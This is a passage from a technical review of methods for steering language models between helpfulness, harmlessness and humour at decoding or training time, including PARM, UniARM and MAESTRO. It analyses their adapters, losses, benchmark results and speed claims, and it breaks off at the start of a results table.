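A middle matrix can still help training without expanding what the adapter can represent. *Mixture-of-Subspaces in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a trainable middle matrix to LoRA, without preference weights. This raised the average accuracy of LLaMA-3 8B on eight commonsense benchmarks from 82.8% to 85.6%. The gain depended on the matrix's starting values. Initializing it to the identity gave 82.6%, no better than LoRA, and initializing it with normally distributed random values gave 80.7%. Every version could represent the same updates, so the differences must come from how training proceeds. Wu and colleagues called their adapter MoSLoRA, a name *UniARM* later used for a different design.

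Once training has fixed **B**₂ and **A**₂, w acts only through the middle matrix, and PBLoRA's main advantage over Panacea is how freely that matrix can vary. A full 4-by-4 matrix can vary in 16 independent ways and a diagonal one in only 4. The linear layer uses just a small part of this freedom, because with two objectives w moves **W**₂ along a straight line from **Φ**₂ to **Φ**₁. Training can point that line in any direction in the 16-dimensional space, but the user only chooses a position on it. PBLoRA also allows updates of higher rank. With two objectives, moving w changes each of Panacea's adapted matrices by an update of rank at most 2, while the limit for PBLoRA with r₂ = 4 is 4.

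### Helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF

For the main experiment, Lin and colleagues split 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF into 8,000 for training, 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. They built every ARM from Alpaca-7B and used each one to guide a frozen copy of the same model, with β = 1 and answers of up to 1,024 tokens. PBLoRA adapted the query, key and value matrices in the attention layers, with r₁ = r₂ = 4. For Rewarded Soups and MOD, they tuned one copy of Alpaca-7B per objective with DPO.

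Two public reward models from the BeaverTails team scored the answers. These are the results over eleven preference vectors, spaced 0.1 apart:

| Method | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |

GenARM has the second-highest hypervolume but the lowest mean inner product. Hypervolume doesn't depend on which weights produced which answers, so this combination suggests that GenARM's answers are good but don't match the requested weights. In the plotted fronts, GenARM's points cluster and leave gaps, while PARM's are spread more evenly. Both observations are consistent with separately trained ARMs having mismatched scales.

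The paper reports PARM's advantage over GenARM as 14.1% in hypervolume and 223.8% in MIP. The second percentage means little because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Adding 2 points to every harmlessness score would add 1 to each method's MIP, since the average harmlessness weight is 0.5. With the same answers, PARM would then score 3.59 and GenARM 1.80, an advantage of 99%, though the difference would still be 1.79 points. Most of that difference probably comes from harmlessness, because the plot's harmlessness axis covers about 25 points and its helpfulness axis about 8.

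PARM was also trained for two epochs (passes through the data), while each of GenARM's ARMs and the tuned models for Rewarded Soups and MOD were trained for one. PARM may have needed the extra epoch because its single adapter had to learn both objectives and every balance between them. But Lin and colleagues did not train GenARM for a second epoch, so we can't tell from the table how much of PARM's lead comes from the extra training.

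### A larger base model and a third objective

Lin and colleagues then used the same 7-billion-parameter PARM to guide Alpaca-65B. They left out Rewarded Soups and standard MOD, which would have required tuning two 65-billion-parameter models, and compared PARM with GenARM and with the version of MOD in which small tuned models guide a large one:

| Method guiding Alpaca-65B | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
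| MOD, small-model version | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 121.73 | 3.46 |

PARM still leads on both measures, but its hypervolume lead over GenARM falls from 14 points to 7. GenARM with the larger base model also scores slightly higher on hypervolume than PARM with a base model one-ninth the size.

The three-objective experiment added humour to helpfulness and harmlessness. Lin and colleagues took 10,000 training dialogues from HH-RLHF, trained ARMs from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA, and used them to guide LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. They tested 36 preference vectors, 30 of which give at least one objective zero weight, so the results mostly describe trade-offs between two objectives at a time.

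| Method guiding LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | HV | MIP | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD, small-model version | 42.92 | 0.92 | 4.59 million |
| GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 | 4.59 million |
| PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 | 1.53 million |

This comparison is fairer because all three methods trained for one epoch. PARM's hypervolume was 85% higher than GenARM's, compared with 14% higher on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the difference is due to the extra dimension, since a cube with 85% more volume has sides only 23% longer, while a square with 14% more area has sides 7% longer. Measured by side length, PARM's lead is still about three times as large as on PKU-SafeRLHF. PARM therefore doesn't need an extra epoch to beat GenARM, although the extra epoch may have widened its lead on PKU-SafeRLHF.

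### What the adapter contributes

PARM changes both the training procedure and the adapter. To test the adapter, Lin and colleagues ran PARM on the safety task with three versions of similar size:

| Adapter in PARM | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea's adapter, rank 8 | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| PBLoRA, no shared block (r₁ = 0, r₂ = 8) | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| PBLoRA, default (r₁ = 4, r₂ = 4) | 113.38 | 2.59 |

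Training one ARM across all weights with Panacea's adapter doubles GenARM's MIP, from 0.80 to 1.62, but raises its hypervolume only from 99.34 to 101.81. On these figures, using a single conditioned ARM accounts for a little under half of PARM's total gain in MIP and less than a fifth of its gain in hypervolume, with the rest coming from PBLoRA.

The second and third rows directly test the expressiveness argument. The version without a shared block can reproduce the default exactly by learning the same values in part of **Φ**₁ and **Φ**₂. Because the weights sum to 1, that part stays constant as w changes. This version is therefore at least as expressive as the default, yet its hypervolume is 9 points lower. Reserving half the adapter for features that w cannot alter apparently makes the task easier to learn, much as Wu and colleagues' starting values affected training without changing what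 their adapter could represent. However, Lin and colleagues report one result per version, with no spread across random seeds, so small differences such as that between 101.81 and 104.42 may be noise.

### Two later repetitions

*UniARM* repeats the safety experiment with the same data split and numbers of epochs, but limits answers to 512 tokens. Most results are close to the originals. PARM scores 108.95 on hypervolume and 2.75 on MIP, and GenARM scores 97.68 on hypervolume. But GenARM's MIP is 1.78, more than double the 0.80 that Lin and colleagues measured, which shrinks PARM's MIP lead from 1.79 points to 0.97. GenARM still seems to follow the weights less closely than PARM, but by a smaller margin than the original figures suggest.

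The other repetition, in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reversed the ranking. It used the same dataset and base model, with 1,000 test prompts and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. PARM's hypervolume was 102.64, below GenARM's 110.66 and MOD's 114.05. The three methods had nearly identical MIPs, from 0.502 to 0.513. With Alpaca-65B, PARM's hypervolume was again lower than GenARM's, at 221.96 against 262.23.

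These scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The MIPs are on a much smaller scale, and GenARM's hypervolume more than doubles with the larger base model, whereas Lin and colleagues found a 16% increase. The plotted fronts also cover only helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.8. If the hypervolumes come from the same weights, they exclude weights of 0 and 1, where a method that follows w closely has the most to gain. This result therefore shows that PARM's lead over GenARM depends on the experimental setup, but it doesn't show that PARM is worse.

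CAGE, a method by Chen and colleagues, treats the objectives as players in a game. At each token, every player offers rewards for some of the 50 likeliest options, up to a limit set by its weight, and an algorithm finds the point at which no player gains by changing its offer. One version trains a single reward model with PARM's architecture and queries it at several preference vectors to get a separate reward for each objective. This version reached a hypervolume of 176.60, compared with PARM's 102.64. PARM queries the model once, at the user's w, so it may not use everything the model has learned. But CAGE divides its rewards by 0.1, whereas Lin and colleagues used β = 1, so stronger guidance could explain part of the improvement.

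### Why decoding is not k times as fast

Lin and colleagues write that replacing k reward models with one makes generation k times as fast. In their own timings with three objectives, PARM took 38.96 seconds and GenARM took 48.39, so PARM was only 1.24 times as fast.

The claim leaves out the frozen language model, which has to process every token under either method. If the model passes simply add up, the speed-up is

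$$\frac{T_{\mathrm{base}} + k\,T_{\mathrm{ARM}}}{T_{\mathrm{base}} + T_{\mathrm{ARM}}}$$

where T_base and T_ARM are the times that the base model and one ARM need. In these timings, each ARM needs about 4.7 seconds, which leaves about 34.2 for the base model. PARM cuts the time spent on reward models from 14.1 seconds to 4.7, which is the promised factor of three, but the base model's 34.2 seconds remain. Even an ARM that took no time at all would make generation only 1.41 times as fast as GenARM.

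The speed-up grows when the ARMs are larger relative to the base model. In *UniARM*'s timings of 7-billion-parameter ARMs guiding a 13-billion-parameter model with three objectives, PARM took 8.69 seconds for 128 tokens and GenARM took 18.61, a factor of 2.1. Based on parameter counts alone, the factor would be about 1.7, so GenARM's implementation probably has other overheads. If the ARM and the base model are equally fast, as they should be in the 7-billion-parameter safety experiment, the formula gives 1.5 for two objectives and 2 for three. The factor approaches k only if the reward model is much slower than the base model, but the purpose of the method is to guide a large model with a small one.

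## UniARM: rescaling shared features according to the weights

UniARM keeps PARM's decoding rule and its training on random preference vectors, but replaces the adapter and adds a second loss. A team from Beihang University and China Telecom published it in February 2026. *UniARM* argues that PARM's adapter, PBLoRA, causes answers that don't match the requested weights.

### The complaint about entangled features

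PBLoRA's shared block should learn the features that helpfulness and harmlessness have in common, and its preference-dependent block should learn what is specific to each. UniARM argues that nothing enforces this division. The shared block may pick up features that matter for only one objective, and the preference-dependent block may miss those features or mix features of different objectives. UniARM calls this feature entanglement.

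PARM's training allows such mixing. The middle matrix of the preference-dependent block is w₁**Φ**₁ + w₂**Φ**₂, and both losses adjust **Φ**₁ at nearly every step. The helpfulness loss affects **Φ**₁ in proportion to w₁² and the harmlessness loss in proportion to w₁w₂. If training draws w uniformly, these factors average 1/3 and 1/6, so helpfulness has only about twice as much influence as harmlessness on the matrix that is supposed to represent helpfulness.

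Entanglement isn't necessarily harmful, though. The model adds the two blocks, so its output depends only on their sum, which can be the same whether or not they are entangled. Entanglement matters only if it makes good solutions harder to find during training.

For the problem of entanglement, the team cites a paper on recognizing human actions in videos. In *Separating Shared and Domain-Specific LoRAs for Multi-Domain Learning*, Takama, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained one shared adapter on three video datasets and a further adapter on each dataset alone. They wrote that it was unclear whether such adapters divide the information as intended, then enforced a division by confining the shared adapter and the specific ones to perpendicular sets of directions. Entanglement is a reasonable worry, but preventing it brought them little benefit. In the design closest to earlier work, accuracy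 changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset. In a design with both kinds of adapter in every layer, it fell from 61.1% to 58.3% on the largest dataset.

### Two prompts as evidence

*UniARM* contains no measurements of PARM's features. Its most specific evidence is the answers that PARM and UniARM each gave to two prompts at eleven preference vectors. On one prompt, a question built on a sexist stereotype, PARM's helpfulness score rose from 4.63 to 7.68 and its harmlessness score fell from −15.69 to −21.12 when the helpfulness weight was lowered from 1.0 to 0.9. Both changes were the opposite of what the new weight called for.

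In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) define a reversal as a fall in an objective's mean score when its weight rises. The following totals count reversals in the scores of these single answers, each out of ten steps, and exclude a change of 0.01 between two identical answers.

| Prompt | PARM, helpfulness | PARM, harmlessness | UniARM, helpfulness | UniARM, harmlessness |
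|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype question | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| How to vandalize a classroom | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

UniARM is steadier, with 5 reversals in 40 steps against PARM's 14, but two prompts are too few to establish a pattern. We also can't tell from the reversals alone what caused them, because even when a model separates its features cleanly, a small change in probabilities can change an early word and thus the rest of the answer.

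The team also points out that PARM's scores on the classroom prompt cluster at the extremes. Its harmlessness score was −36.25 at equal weights and 15.69 at a helpfulness weight of 0.3. PARM's loss would produce a jump like this even with perfect training. When two responses have conflicting labels, the loss is lowest when the more helpful one leads in log probability by log(w₁/w₂)/β_r. Lin and colleagues set β_r to 0.01, so this lead drops from zero at equal weights to about −40 at w = (0.4, 0.6), which is overwhelming odds in favour of the more harmless response. UniARM uses the same β_r, and its harmlessness score rose from −16.00 to 8.94 as the helpfulness weight fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

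Direct evidence of entanglement would have to come from inside PARM. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) examined a network that answers questions about images, mapping which parts of an image its final features came from and looking for patterns in the learned parameters through which the question controls the network. A similar study of PARM could test whether the output of its shared block carries information about only one objective. Without such a study, the case for entanglement rests on UniARM's better scores, which could have other causes.

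### MoSLoRA: scaling and shifting one set of features

UniARM's adapter, MoSLoRA (Preference-Modulated & Shared Low-Rank Adaptation), extracts a single set of features for all objectives, and w controls how strongly each feature counts. Its use of small trainable middle matrices comes from Wu and colleagues' adapter of the same name.

MoSLoRA starts from a one-sentence description of each objective. For helpfulness it is "The response should provide useful resources and suggestions to the user." For harmlessness, the response should avoid content that is "offensive, discriminatory, or harmful". The ARM's embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, converts the descriptions into vectors o₁ and o₂, and the preference weights mix them:

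$$o(w) = w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2$$

Each adapted matrix **W**₀ then processes its input h in two stages. The first computes the shared features, which don't depend on w:

$$h' = (\mathbf{W}_0 + \mathbf{B}_1\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{A}_1)\,h$$

The second computes a scaling vector γ and a shift vector η from the mixed description and applies them to the shared features:

$$\gamma = \mathbf{B}_2\mathbf{W}_{\gamma}\mathbf{A}_2\,o(w), \qquad \eta = \mathbf{B}_2\mathbf{W}_{\eta}\mathbf{A}_2\,o(w)$$

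$$\tilde{h} = (1+\gamma)\odot h' + \eta$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature has its own multiplier. Perez and colleagues' network uses the same operation, with the question in place of the preference weights. Adding 1 to γ keeps the features at their original strength when γ is zero, which UniARM says stabilizes early training.

Suppose one shared feature has the value 2. With all the weight on helpfulness, let γ = 0.5 and η = 0, so the feature becomes 1.5 × 2 = 3. With all the weight on harmlessness, let γ = −1 and η = 0.3, so the original value is multiplied by 0 and only the shift of 0.3 remains. At w = (0.8, 0.2), γ is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and η is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the feature becomes 1.2 × 2 + 0.06 = 2.46.

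That is also 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.3, because γ and η are linear in w. The models for different weights therefore lie on a straight line between the two vertex models, as with Panacea and PARM. The team stresses that UniARM, unlike PARM, does not combine separate matrices according to w. However, mixing the description vectors produces the same kind of line.

The wording of the descriptions may not matter much either. The embeddings stay frozen and the adapter learns how to use them, so two arbitrary vectors could probably label the objectives just as well, though the team did not test this.

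MoSLoRA and PBLoRA differ in how w can change a matrix. In PBLoRA, with the usual setting r₂ = 4, w can add new combinations of the inputs to the output, but the change has a rank of at most 4. In MoSLoRA, w can only turn existing features up, down or off, but it can do this to all 4,096 outputs of a matrix at once, so the change can have full rank.

For a fixed w, an operator can merge the whole adapter into the model:

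$$\tilde{\mathbf{W}} = \mathrm{diag}(1+\gamma)\,(\mathbf{W}_0 + \mathbf{B}_1\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{A}_1), \qquad \tilde{b} = b + \eta$$

The diagonal matrix multiplies each row of the merged matrix by the corresponding feature's scale, and the shift becomes part of the layer's bias b, a constant added to its output. The ARM then runs as fast as one without an adapter.

With two objectives, MoSLoRA and PBLoRA have the same number of parameters. Each additional objective adds 16 parameters per adapted matrix to PBLoRA and none to MoSLoRA. *UniARM* presents this as an advantage, but even with ten objectives MoSLoRA has only 0.2% fewer parameters.

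### The global loss

UniARM keeps PARM's separate loss for each objective, which its team calls local, and adds a global loss based on one overall label per pair. Two public reward models score both responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the response with the higher weighted sum under the current w counts as the better one. If ℓ_w is the ARM loss on these overall labels, training minimizes

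$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\ell_i(\rho_w) \;+\; \kappa\,\ell_w(\rho_w)\Big]$$

The constant κ (λ in the paper) is 0.5 in the safety experiment and 0.2 in the three-objective one. The paper describes the global loss as a regularizer that smooths training and reduces overfitting to single objectives.

The global loss also accounts for how far apart the two responses' scores are, which PARM's loss ignores. In the earlier pair, the full answer scores 1 point higher than the refusal on helpfulness and 7 points lower on harmlessness. If each objective's label goes to the higher-scoring response, PARM's loss at w = (0.8, 0.2) is lowest when the ARM gives the full answer an 80% chance of being preferred. The weighted sum of the scores favours the refusal by 0.6 points, so adding the global loss with κ = 0.5 lowers that target to 0.8/1.5, or 53%. Above a helpfulness weight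 of 0.875, the overall label switches to the full answer and the global loss raises the target instead.

However, the weighted sum depends on the scales of the two reward models, and *UniARM* mentions no rescaling. UniARM's answers to the classroom prompt at the two vertices differ by 16 points in helpfulness and 62 in harmlessness. The harmless answer would therefore get the overall label unless helpfulness had a weight of about 0.8 or more. Karouzos and Aletras avoid this problem by standardizing each reward across a group of responses to the same prompt before applying the weights.

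The reward models that label UniARM's training pairs also score its final answers, which may favour it. PARM had the same training settings, but the paper doesn't specify whether PARM also trained on these labels. If PARM trained on the dataset's original annotations instead, some of UniARM's lead could come from learning which answers those reward models score highly.

### Results on three base models

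The team repeated PARM's safety experiment on Alpaca-7B, then used the same ARMs to guide Alpaca-65B. In the third experiment, they added humour as an objective and used ARMs built from Tülu 2 7B to guide Tülu 2 13B on HH-RLHF prompts.

| Guided model | Measure | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | HV | 97.68 | 108.95 | 129.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | MIP | 1.78 | 2.75 | 3.58 |
| Alpaca-65B | HV | 111.72 | 120.85 | 131.81 |
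| Alpaca-65B | MIP | 1.99 | 3.52 | 3.76 |
| Tülu 2 13B | HV | 97.37 | 119.16 | 125.62 |
| Tülu 2 13B | MIP | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.34 |

UniARM leads in every experiment, and PARM trained for as many epochs each time, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. UniARM's hypervolume is 18.5% larger than PARM's on Alpaca-7B, 9.1% larger on Alpaca-65B and 5.4% larger on Tülu 2. The first two figures compare areas and the third compares volumes. Converted to side lengths, the leads are about 9%, 4% and 2%, which is a steeper drop than the hypervolume percentages suggest.

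The larger Alpaca model also helped UniARM much less than it helped PARM, raising hypervolume by under 3 points compared with 12. UniARM guiding the 7-billion-parameter model beat PARM guiding the 65-billion-parameter one on both measures. Perhaps UniARM gained less from the larger model because it was already close to the highest scores these reward models give.

The Tülu 2 experiment used a β of 0.1 instead of 1, which raises the ARM's probabilities to the tenth power, so the ARM guided generation much more strongly than in the safety experiments. UniARM and PARM each had 6.29 million trainable parameters and generated text at the same speed.

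### Separating the adapter from the loss

UniARM changes both the adapter and the loss, so the team also tested versions without some of the parts on the Alpaca-7B safety task:

| Version | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| PARM, with PBLoRA | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| MoSLoRA, no shared module, no global loss | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| MoSLoRA, no global loss | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| MoSLoRA with global loss | 129.16 | 3.58 |

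Replacing PBLoRA with MoSLoRA accounts for 14.6 of the 20.2 points gained in hypervolume, and the global loss adds the other 5.6. For MIP the split is more even, with 0.48 from the adapter and 0.35 from the loss. UniARM did not test PBLoRA with the global loss, so PARM might have gained just as much from it. UniARM also reports only one result per version, and PARM's hypervolume differs by 4.4 points between the UniARM paper and the original PARM paper, so the 5.6-point gain from the global loss is not far above the variation between experiments.

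Without the shared module, MoSLoRA falls below PARM and ends up close to GenARM. Only that module can learn new features. The remaining modulation part can only rescale and shift what the frozen matrices already compute, even with its rank doubled to 8 to make up for the missing module. PBLoRA lost only 9 points without its shared block in Lin and colleagues' test, because its other block can also learn new features.

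The ablation supports the claim that MoSLoRA is a better adapter than PBLoRA on this task, but it can't confirm that entanglement was PBLoRA's problem. The two adapters also differ in the rank of the changes that w can make and in whether w can shift features directly, and either difference could explain the gain. A more direct test would be to force PBLoRA's blocks apart, as Takama and colleagues did with theirs, and check whether PARM improves.

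UniARM acknowledges in its appendix that the method was tested mainly on aligning models with human preferences. It suggests trying other trade-offs, such as creativity against factual accuracy, diversity against consistency, and reasoning performance against computational cost. Each of these would require a new training run and a way to label response pairs for each new objective, even though the trade-off itself is easy to describe in a sentence.

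## MAESTRO: weights written in the prompt, and the choice of which weights to train on

Panacea, PARM and UniARM each need a special adapter to feed w into a model. The simplest alternative is to write the weights in the prompt and train the model to act on them. MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, works this way. A request for w = (0.2, 0.8) begins "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective and then the user's question. The operator runs one ordinary model and changes w by editing a few words. Most of MAESTRO's design is about choosing which weights the model should see during training.

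### Target scores in the prompt

The first methods of this kind put scores in the prompt instead of weights. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, describe each response by seven attributes, including helpfulness, humour and toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 9. Their training has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the attribute scores that people gave to responses in a public dataset.
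2. Use that model to score the responses in other datasets, including HH-RLHF.
3. Fine-tune a language model to reproduce each response, given its prompt and its scores.
4. Sample new responses with the requested quality set to 9, score them, and fine-tune again on the responses and the scores they actually received.

This avoids reinforcement learning, and the model can learn from bad responses as well as good ones because each comes with its scores. However, the imitation step doesn't check whether a response matches the scores in the prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges this weakness and describes a second version, SteerLM 2.0, which samples several responses to each request and trains the model towards those that best match the requested attributes.

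Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, also train by supervised fine-tuning, but take the scores from reward models and add a rule that converts the user's preferences into target scores. They report using about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective RLHF. Lee and colleagues measured about 20% in their own setting (20.12 hours against 101.94). The percentage depends on how many preference vectors the RLHF baseline has to cover.

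A user who specifies target scores can request a combination that no answer achieves. For example, no answer to the methamphetamine question is both very helpful and very harmless. Weights avoid this problem because every w has a best answer. The conversion rule in Rewards-in-Context also requires the range of each reward in advance.

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) moved closer to weights with directional preference alignment, which represents a preference as a direction in reward space. The direction is a vector of length 1, so w = (0.8, 0.2) becomes roughly (0.97, 0.24). It specifies which way the model should push the rewards but not how far. The aim was to serve every user with a single model, since building a different model for each preference forces the operator to keep switching between them.

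### MO-ODPO

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weights themselves in the prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, trains on responses that the model writes during training. For each prompt it does the following:

1. Draw a random w, rounded to one decimal place, and add a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" to the prompt.
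2. Generate two responses.
3. Score both with reward models that see only the original prompt.
4. Label the response with the higher weighted sum as preferred, and apply the DPO loss.

Suppose one response is a full answer that scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and the other is a refusal that scores 0.1 and 0.9. At w = (0.8, 0.2), the weighted sums are 0.76 and 0.26, so the full answer is preferred. At w = (0.2, 0.8), they are 0.34 and 0.74, so the refusal is preferred. The same pair of responses therefore gets opposite labels under different prompts, and the model can fit both labels only by using the weights in the prompt.

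Gupta and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, on HH-RLHF and obtained a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaging two experts trained with online DPO produced a wider front, with higher scores on each objective alone but worse trade-offs between them.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to say what following the weights means. A user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, w = (0.8, 0.2), MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks. At (0.2, 0.8), it refused and mentioned fines and prison. The paper presents this as a good balance, but one could equally say that the model gave harmlessness more weight than the user specified, since even at (0.8, 0.2) it didn't help with the request.

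### The distribution of training weights

Any method that trains one model on random preference vectors needs a distribution to draw them from. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to 1. With two objectives and the same concentration a for both, the probability density of the helpfulness weight u is proportional to

$$\big[u\,(1-u)\big]^{a-1}$$

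When a = 1, every weight is equally likely. Smaller values favour the extremes and larger ones favour the centre:

| Concentration a | Share of draws with u below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Share with u between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

At a concentration of 5, only about one training prompt in 560 has a weight within 0.1 of an extreme.

Lee and colleagues trained the same prompt-conditioned model under all three distributions. The centre-heavy distribution worked best for helpfulness against harmlessness on HH-RLHF, even though training almost never included an extreme weight. It worked worst for humour against helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Sampling near the extremes recovered much of that front.

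Gupta and colleagues had found a similar reversal. On HH-RLHF, MO-ODPO trained with low concentrations produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On Reddit summaries, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the post, high concentrations clustered the responses around a single point on the front. They chose concentrations of 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for the summaries. The 2024 paper Conditional Language Policy, whose method mixes parameters according to w, reported the same sensitivity in a prompt-conditioned baseline, which became easier to steer as the distribution of training weights narrowed.

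A possible explanation is that the best distribution depends on how much the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models rank a pair of responses in the same order (chance would give 50%). On HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed on only 26% of pairs, and the humour and helpfulness models on 38%. The summary quality and faithfulness models agreed on 44%. When objectives conflict strongly, small changes in w near the centre change which response is best, so the model has to respond to small differences in the weights. A model trained mostly on extreme weights only has to distinguish two cases. When objectives conflict less, one response may suit all the central weights, and the model learns to vary its answers only from the extremes. This explanation fits the results, but there are too few results to establish it.

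### Training against the worst distribution

Panacea, MO-ODPO and PARM fix the distribution of preference vectors before training and optimize the average result over it. Lee and colleagues show why this average can be a poor guide. Suppose 10% of the preference vectors are hard to serve, and a change to the model raises its weighted reward by 0.5 on the other 90% but lowers it by 0.5 on the hard 10%. The average rises by 0.4, so training favors the change. If the hard vectors already had the lowest returns, the change also lowers the worst-case return by 0.5.

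MAESTRO therefore lets the distribution change during training. Write J(θ, w) for the model's mean rewards when the prompt asks for w. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{a_1,\,a_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(a_1, a_2)}\big[\,w \cdot J(\theta, w)\,\big]$$

The inner minimization, called the adversary, adjusts the two concentrations to minimize the average return, which moves the training weights to where the model scores worst. The outer maximization then trains the model on those weights. Because a₁ and a₂ can differ, the distribution can favor one objective as well as narrow or widen.

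The adversary picks a Dirichlet distribution over w, which always covers a neighbourhood of weights. If it picked the single worst w, training would improve the model only at that point and would jump to another w as soon as that one became the worst. MAESTRO keeps each concentration between 0.001 and 100, and even when both are 100, the helpfulness weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

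*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also changes weights during reinforcement learning, guided by hypervolume or by gradients. It combines the rewards using these changing weights, to find better trade-offs than fixed weights do. MAESTRO changes only how often different prompts appear, and still rewards each response according to the w in its prompt.

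### One update of the adversary

Each iteration begins with eight prompts, each with its own weights w drawn from the current distribution. The model answers them, the reward models score the answers, and MAESTRO converts the scores into soft ranks. For each objective, an answer's soft rank is the average of σ(r − r′) over the other answers in the batch, where r is the answer's reward and r′ is the other answer's. Soft ranks lie between 0 and 1, which stops an objective with larger rewards from dominating. An answer's payoff R is the weighted sum of its soft ranks, using the w from its prompt.

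The concentrations then change according to

$$g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} (R_j - \bar{R})\,\big(\log w_{j,i} - \psi(a_i) + \psi(a_1 + a_2)\big), \qquad a_i \leftarrow a_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$$

Here B is the number of answers, R̄ is their average payoff, and η is the step size, which is 0.1 for two objectives. The second bracket measures how much a higher aᵢ would raise the chance of drawing that w. In it, ψ is the digamma function, which comes from the Dirichlet's normalizing constant. Multiplying by an exponential keeps the concentrations positive.

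Take a batch of two answers, with both concentrations at their starting value of 1:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Rewards | 0 and 0 | 2 and −1 |
| Soft ranks | 0.12 and 0.73 | 0.88 and 0.27 |
| Payoff R | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The average payoff is 0.62, so the two answers' payoffs differ from it by −0.20 and +0.20. Since ψ(2) − ψ(1) = 1, the second bracket is log w + 1. For helpfulness it is 0.31 in answer 1 and 0.89 in answer 2, and for harmlessness it is 0.31 and −1.30. This gives g₁ ≈ 0.058 and g₂ ≈ −0.159. The helpfulness concentration falls to 0.994 and the harmlessness concentration rises to 1.016. The average helpfulness weight in the next draw is 0.495 instead of 0.5, a small step away from the weights that scored well. One pass through the BeaverTails training prompts takes about 470 iterations, so these small changes can accumulate.

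MAESTRO then uses PPO to train the model on a second batch of 64 prompts, with weights drawn from the updated distribution. For each objective, it estimates how much better the response did than expected, then combines these estimates using w. PPO makes the better-than-expected responses more likely while limiting how much their probabilities can change in one update. This step uses the raw rewards instead of soft ranks, so differences in scale between reward models still affect what the model learns.

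The adversary's signal is noisy because it compares answers to different prompts, so the model can appear to do poorly on the weights w just because they were paired with an unusually hard question. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that an update based on soft ranks is a heuristic and does not follow the exact gradient of the minimax objective.

### Low returns and undertrained weights

The minimax objective selects the weights with the lowest return, which are not necessarily the ones that need more training. In the first worked example, the available answers scored (0, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 0) for helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that always picks the best answer for the given weights earns 10 at either extreme, 7 at equal weights, and a minimum of 6.67 when the helpfulness weight is two-thirds. The exact adversary would concentrate training at that minimum, even though more training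 could not improve the model.

When two objectives conflict, the model can score highly at an extreme weight, where only one objective counts, but has to compromise in the middle. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's return is much higher at the two vertices than near the centre, and they take this as a sign that the adversary works on genuinely conflicting trade-offs. It may also mean that the adversary moves to the middle however well the model has learned it. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing each return with the best attainable return for the same w, which would take the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid. The paper doesn't plot how the concentrations changed during training.

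The theory doesn't settle this either. Lee and colleagues prove that if one set of parameters comes within ε of the best attainable return at every w, it is also within ε of the best worst-case return and, at positive weights, approximately Pareto optimal. With ε = 0, their assumption is the capacity assumption behind Panacea's theorem. But a model that is optimal at every w is optimal under any distribution of w, so choosing the distribution adversarially then brings no benefit. Adversarial choice can help only when capacity or training time is limited, and in that case the support for it comes from the 90-and-10 example above and from experiments.

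### Results on BeaverTails

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained every method on Llama-2-7B, using ordinary LoRA adapters for all but Panacea, which needs its own kind. Small GPT-2 reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness in both training and evaluation. The results are averages over five random seeds on BeaverTails, with eleven preference vectors. Each method's lowest and highest returns are its weighted scores at the preference vectors where it performed worst and best.

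| Method | HV | MIP | Lowest return | Highest return | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
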